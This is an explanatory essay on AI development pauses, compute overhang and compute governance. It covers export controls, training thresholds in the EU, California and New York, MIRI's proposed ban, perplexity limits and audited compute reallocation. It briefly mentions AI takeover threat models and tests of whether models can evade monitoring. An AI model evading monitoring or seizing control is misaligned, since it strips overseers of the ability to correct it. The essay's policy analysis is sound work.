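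The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disputes the argument itself, which in its older form held that if the smartest AIs always needed most of the world's hardware, no breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of them. The supplement answers that the hardware used for training becomes available to run copies once training ends. In the example above, one copy needs only a millionth of the cluster. The supplement adds that steady progress can still be too fast to adapt to. Human intelligence evolved gradually, but other animals had no time to adjust to what people did with it.

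Its other objection is that building more AIs sooner doesn't teach anyone how to make them care about what their designers want. Altman disagrees, writing that OpenAI's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. How much researchers learn from each new generation matters more than the size of the overhang. If they learn little, they lose little when several generations arrive at once, and a pause gives them extra time for other work.

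### Whether developers would catch up

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple possibilities. After a pause, developers might resume at their old pace, or they might catch up to where they would have been without the pause.

Suppose a dangerous level of capability is four years away and a three-year pause begins now. If developers then resume at the old pace, they reach that level after seven years, and researchers still get four years to work with gradually improving models. If developers catch up completely, they reach it after four years, as they would have without a pause, but researchers get only the last year to work with improving models. If the dangerous level were only two years away, the pause would delay it by at least a year.

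Stein-Perlman expects an outcome between these cases and gives reasons why complete catch-up is unlikely. A training run of 10^28 operations will go better if the developer did one of 10^27 the year before. New models also bring in revenue, investment and talented staff, which help build the next ones. Physical construction takes time too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time between starting a project and releasing the product.

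*Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that a pause would reduce demand for everything that goes into AI progress. Chip makers would invest less, companies would do less research and fewer people would enter the field. According to the essay, the time safety researchers lose would also depend on how quickly developers could use up an overhang. If the last stretch before superintelligence would otherwise have taken two years, developers would have to finish it in a few months for the researchers to lose much time.

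Readers replied that a realistic pause would limit only the largest training runs. Companies would still want chips to run existing models, and research already under way would continue for years. This objection is a serious problem for the essay's argument about demand, but less of a problem for its argument about timing, since developers would still have to build and test the larger models.

Whether a pause leads to a sudden jump in capability depends partly on how it ends. There is no jump if the limit stays in place and nobody evades it, and Stein-Perlman suggests raising a limit gradually instead of removing it all at once. In *AI Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly objects that policies that keep dangerous technology in few hands make a shock more sudden when it does come.

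### Overhangs in other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical examples in several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies. An example had to show steady progress, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. The catch-up had to come from better inputs, as it would from better chips in AI. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

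The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Speeds then rose rapidly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause. Few people were trying to break the record, so a jet-powered car may have come later than it could have.

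Other apparent matches had different causes. Optical cables improved rapidly after a pause, but the pause came from a technical problem that took three simultaneous changes to solve. Particle accelerators advanced in bursts when physicists invented new designs. For alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933, Heninger found no usable data on production costs, and people drank less after the ban than before it.

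Heninger concludes that overhang is possible but shouldn't be expected by default. One reason is that governments rarely lift restrictions completely. American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and strict guidelines replaced the suspension a year later. A ban may also drive away investors and students, and it may slow progress in an input if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for it, as AI does for GPUs.

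A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the study proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as another case. The treaty restricted warships until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The reader estimated that American aircraft carrier strength then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger looked into it but found no data on naval tonnage accurate to within a factor of two. The war also explains the growth better than the treaty does, since the United States would have built carriers to fight Japan anyway.

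The study is useful evidence that catch-up isn't automatic. It is weaker evidence that catch-up is rare, because Heninger doesn't count how many of the pauses had outside causes, and very few may have. A reader of the AI Impacts blog argued that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record, the one case that showed rapid catch-up, resembles AI in this respect because other buyers paid for the better engines.

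### The chip shortage of 2026

Newman argues that AI's rapid growth since 2022 used up an existing overhang. Before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making chips for AI. A vast amount of digital text was also available for training, and most office work already took place on computers. By 2026, demand for chips had outgrown supply. In late March, some heavy users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

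Few chips are idle during a shortage, but a company can move chips from one use to another. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* reports that OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, to free up compute. A company with an AI that could do research would have a much stronger reason to do the same. Because of the shortage, running many copies of the AI would cost the company sales, but it would still have the chips to run them.

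Scarce chips also encourage researchers to find efficient methods now, which leaves fewer easy improvements for a later AI to discover all at once. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads work on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, told Fortune (2026) that limited access to GPUs inside NVIDIA motivated the work to make them efficient. But researchers need chips for experiments, so a shortage may also slow the search.

The shortage limits how far developers could scale up the day after a pause ended, because they couldn't buy ten times as many chips. But it also weakens the claim that chip makers would lose interest during a pause, since customers already want more tokens than existing chips can produce. If capacity kept doubling every seven months, the world would have 35 times as much after three years, far more than the 2.8-fold gain per dollar. Developers could then move chips from serving customers to training.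 Newman doubts that growth can stay this fast, because by 2030 AI will probably be using most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing, leaving little to take over from other products.

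## Controlling computation, and what falling costs do to the controls

Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring or restricting chips and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, made the first full case for it. AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in seconds. Chips are much easier to control because they are physical objects.

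A large cluster is hard to hide. The 100,000 chips in the previous section's example draw up to 70 megawatts, as much as a town, and they need a building, cooling and a connection to the grid. Because chips are physical goods, a government can withhold them from a buyer. It can also count them and estimate how many operations they perform. Few firms make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

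These advantages apply to computing power in bulk. Nobody can find a gaming computer from its electricity use, so the controls become less able to restrict a capability as the access effect makes it possible on smaller machines.

### The rules in force

Governments use export controls to withhold chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules several times. Governments can also learn where large clusters are by requiring companies to register them. An American executive order of 2023 required companies to report any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

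Compute thresholds attach legal duties to models that took more than a set number of operations to train. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25. A general-purpose model above it counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

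California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training on feedback about the model's own attempts). The law places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, who must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same computation and revenue thresholds but allows only 72 hours for a report. None of the three laws caps the size of a training run.

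### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it will take 1.7 × 10^25 operations in a year, 2.8 × 10^24 in two years and 4.6 × 10^23 in three. The computation required will fall below the Californian threshold almost at once and below the European one after about 15 months, although the capability will be just as dangerous.

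A government could lower its threshold sixfold every year to keep up. After five years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would cover runs costing as little as about $24,000 at the October 2026 rent for an H100, so the regulator would be supervising university departments and hobbyists.

Even if the threshold stays the same, the regulator's workload will grow because training budgets are growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will have passed 10^26. Many of these will be far from the frontier by then. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more models than the regulator's staff can handle and still miss dangerous ones.

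Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress was the main source of recent gains in capability. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. Most of these models are therefore not "frontier models" under SB 53, but Anthropic is still covered by the law if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the 10^26 threshold.

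backslashN thought this was very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another reader drew the conclusion that secret projects would be easier than people had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. A third, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. Kaplan's statement covers most models, not all, and Nesov guessed that one of the strongest had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations and would still take 10^26 with the better methods of 2026. These are an outsider's guesses, and at sixfold a year they buy little time anyway.

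Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so restricting chips could slow developers down even if people can no longer tell much about a model from the size of its final training run.

### Whether thresholds are still worth having

Compute thresholds are best defended as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, which is how Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using them in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the rules will usually end up with a weaker model. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Regulators should therefore use the operation count to determine who has to notify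 the government and run tests, and the test results to determine which precautions are required.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. A model can become more capable by using more compute when it answers a question, and counts of training operations don't include that compute. A developer can also distil a larger model into a smaller one, or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the compute used for the original.

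Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the purpose of thresholds, but later developments have supported Hooker on the technical question. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the computation used in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages usually added around 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. But those stages can improve a model more than their small share of the computation would suggest. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

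Lawmakers have kept the thresholds anyway. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested, calls them "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends a way to update the numbers or replace the metric. SB 53 accordingly requires a yearly review of its definitions. That seems reasonable for a law that mainly requires disclosure, where a wrong threshold leads to some wasted paperwork or a missed report. In a ban, the same error would let someone build what the ban was meant to prevent.

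### Lower limits and limits on research

The most thorough plan for a ban is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but the ban would rule out new runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

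| Threshold (operations) | Use | Chip cost of a run that size | When a capability that takes 10^26 today slips under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Duties in California and New York | $190 million | Almost at once |
| 10^25 | Duties in the EU | $19 million | 15 months |
| 10^24 | Ban in MIRI's proposal | $1.9 million | 2 years 7 months |
| 10^22 | Monitoring in MIRI's proposal | $19,000 | 5 years 2 months |

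To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they would take 18 days to complete a run of 10^22 operations and five years to complete one of 10^24. Somebody with a permitted cluster could therefore secretly do a run that requires approval, but could hardly do a prohibited one.

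The table's last column assumes that methods keep improving, and Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms to slow that improvement. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below the ban's threshold after more than six and a half years instead of two and a half. The coalition could also change its thresholds later.

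Research is much harder to police than chips. The proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs raised it only 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, so the balance may differ at the frontier. If it is similar there, inspectors would have to watch people who clean up web text for training as well as people who design models.

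The plan acknowledges serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, companies and investors would lose money, inspections could leak secrets, and enforcement tools could help authoritarian governments. It also acknowledges that there is currently no political will for it. It argues for going ahead anyway because, in its view, a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone and partial measures would gain little. It estimates that an American pause on its own might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

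### Slower chips

An older proposal, from Anthony Berglas's essay *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren*, is to limit the production of ever more powerful computers to deprive any AI of processing power. *Slowing Moore's Law*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, explains why governments could regulate chip production in practice. A plant that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars, and each new generation costs more than the last. Only a few companies can afford one, so regulators would have a handful of large sites to inspect.

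The supply chain is still that concentrated, but the proposal now addresses the smaller cause of falling costs. With price-performance doubling every two years and algorithms improving sixfold a year, the cost of a capability falls about 8.5-fold a year, or a hundredfold in 26 months. If chips stopped improving tomorrow but algorithms did not, the hundredfold fall would take 31 months. That five-month delay is a small benefit for holding back every industry that uses computers.

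That calculation is a little unfair to Berglas, because researchers with worse chips would run fewer experiments and find fewer improvements. But factories could make up for the lower quality by producing more chips of the old kind. To limit the world's computing power, governments would have to restrict the number of chips as well as their quality, which would require something like MIRI's tracking system.

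### Limits on what a model can do

If regulators can learn less and less about a model from the number of operations, they could measure the model instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A log-perplexity of 0.7 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

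Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree on a log-perplexity limit and not cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Such a limit doesn't weaken as training methods improve, because it applies to the result of training regardless of how many operations it took.

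It could bind very soon. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. The company's models would pass through Pachocki's window in less than seven weeks at the new rate, compared with 11 months at the old one.

Companies would first have to agree on how to measure. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, and the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.54. An outside body could solve this by testing every model on the same text and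 dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because it improves a model without changing its pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Thomas Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training.

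Larsen and colleagues also describe how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Unused methods would also build up, as in other pauses, and could leak to rivals. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they value the delay and expect that companies could amend a poor standard once it was in place.

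Anthropic would rather combine several measurements: what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. These measurements reflect the danger more directly than a count of operations, but they come later, when the model already exists and could be stolen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation to include a speed limit on AI systems building their successors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this principle and four others.

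A voluntary limit binds only the companies that accept it. If only the leading companies stopped at a limit, developers of open-weight models could reach it within months and go past it.

### Limits on how companies use their chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Thomas Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regulating how a company uses all of its chips, including for the experiments that lead to better methods. Each company would log every job, classify it by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. In the paper's example, a company uses about two-thirds of its compute to develop more capable AI and 19% to serve customers. It would cut the development share to about a fifth and use most of the freed chips to serve customers, raising that share to 51%.

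Reallocating compute costs a company less than leaving chips idle, especially during a shortage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already provides a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Classification is the weak point, since a lot of safety research also makes models more useful. A company could also hide work on somebody else's chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the original version of the proposal, estimates that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies were trying hard to cheat.

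Capping research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, by their rough estimate. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces research compute 4.4-fold, and if the company's total compute doubles every seven months, research compute returns to its earlier level after 15 months. The cap would have to keep tightening to hold research compute constant as the total grows.

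Larsen and Dean say that a year's delay is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement. The audited logs may be more useful than the delay, because nearly every other limit on AI development needs some way to show that a company isn't breaking it on unmonitored chips.

### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

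All of these controls act on the people who build AI or on the chips they use. As the cost falls, more people build AI, and supervising them all eventually becomes impractical and undesirable. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that, four years after GPT-3 came out, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than it used. Two years after GPT-3's release, one company already offered the same performance for a tenth of the original cost.

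They recommend that society also prepare for capabilities it can't contain, and they group these preparations by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence stops the attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. A company whose staff might be tricked into giving up passwords by convincing AI-written emails can keep staff contact details private, train people to recognise such emails and let only a few employees open the most sensitive files. Remedies for attacks on power stations and other infrastructure include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

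Such measures work whether the attacker's model took 10^26 operations or 10^22, so falling costs do not make them obsolete. They also leave useful applications alone. Better defences against disease hinder terrorists without hindering medical students, who would lose out if developers removed knowledge of viruses from their models. But defences take money and time to build, which is a good reason to slow the spread of a capability even when nobody can stop it.

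Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI. The scheme is much less useful against a sudden takeover of the kind MIRI fears, because remedies work only if people can still carry them out.
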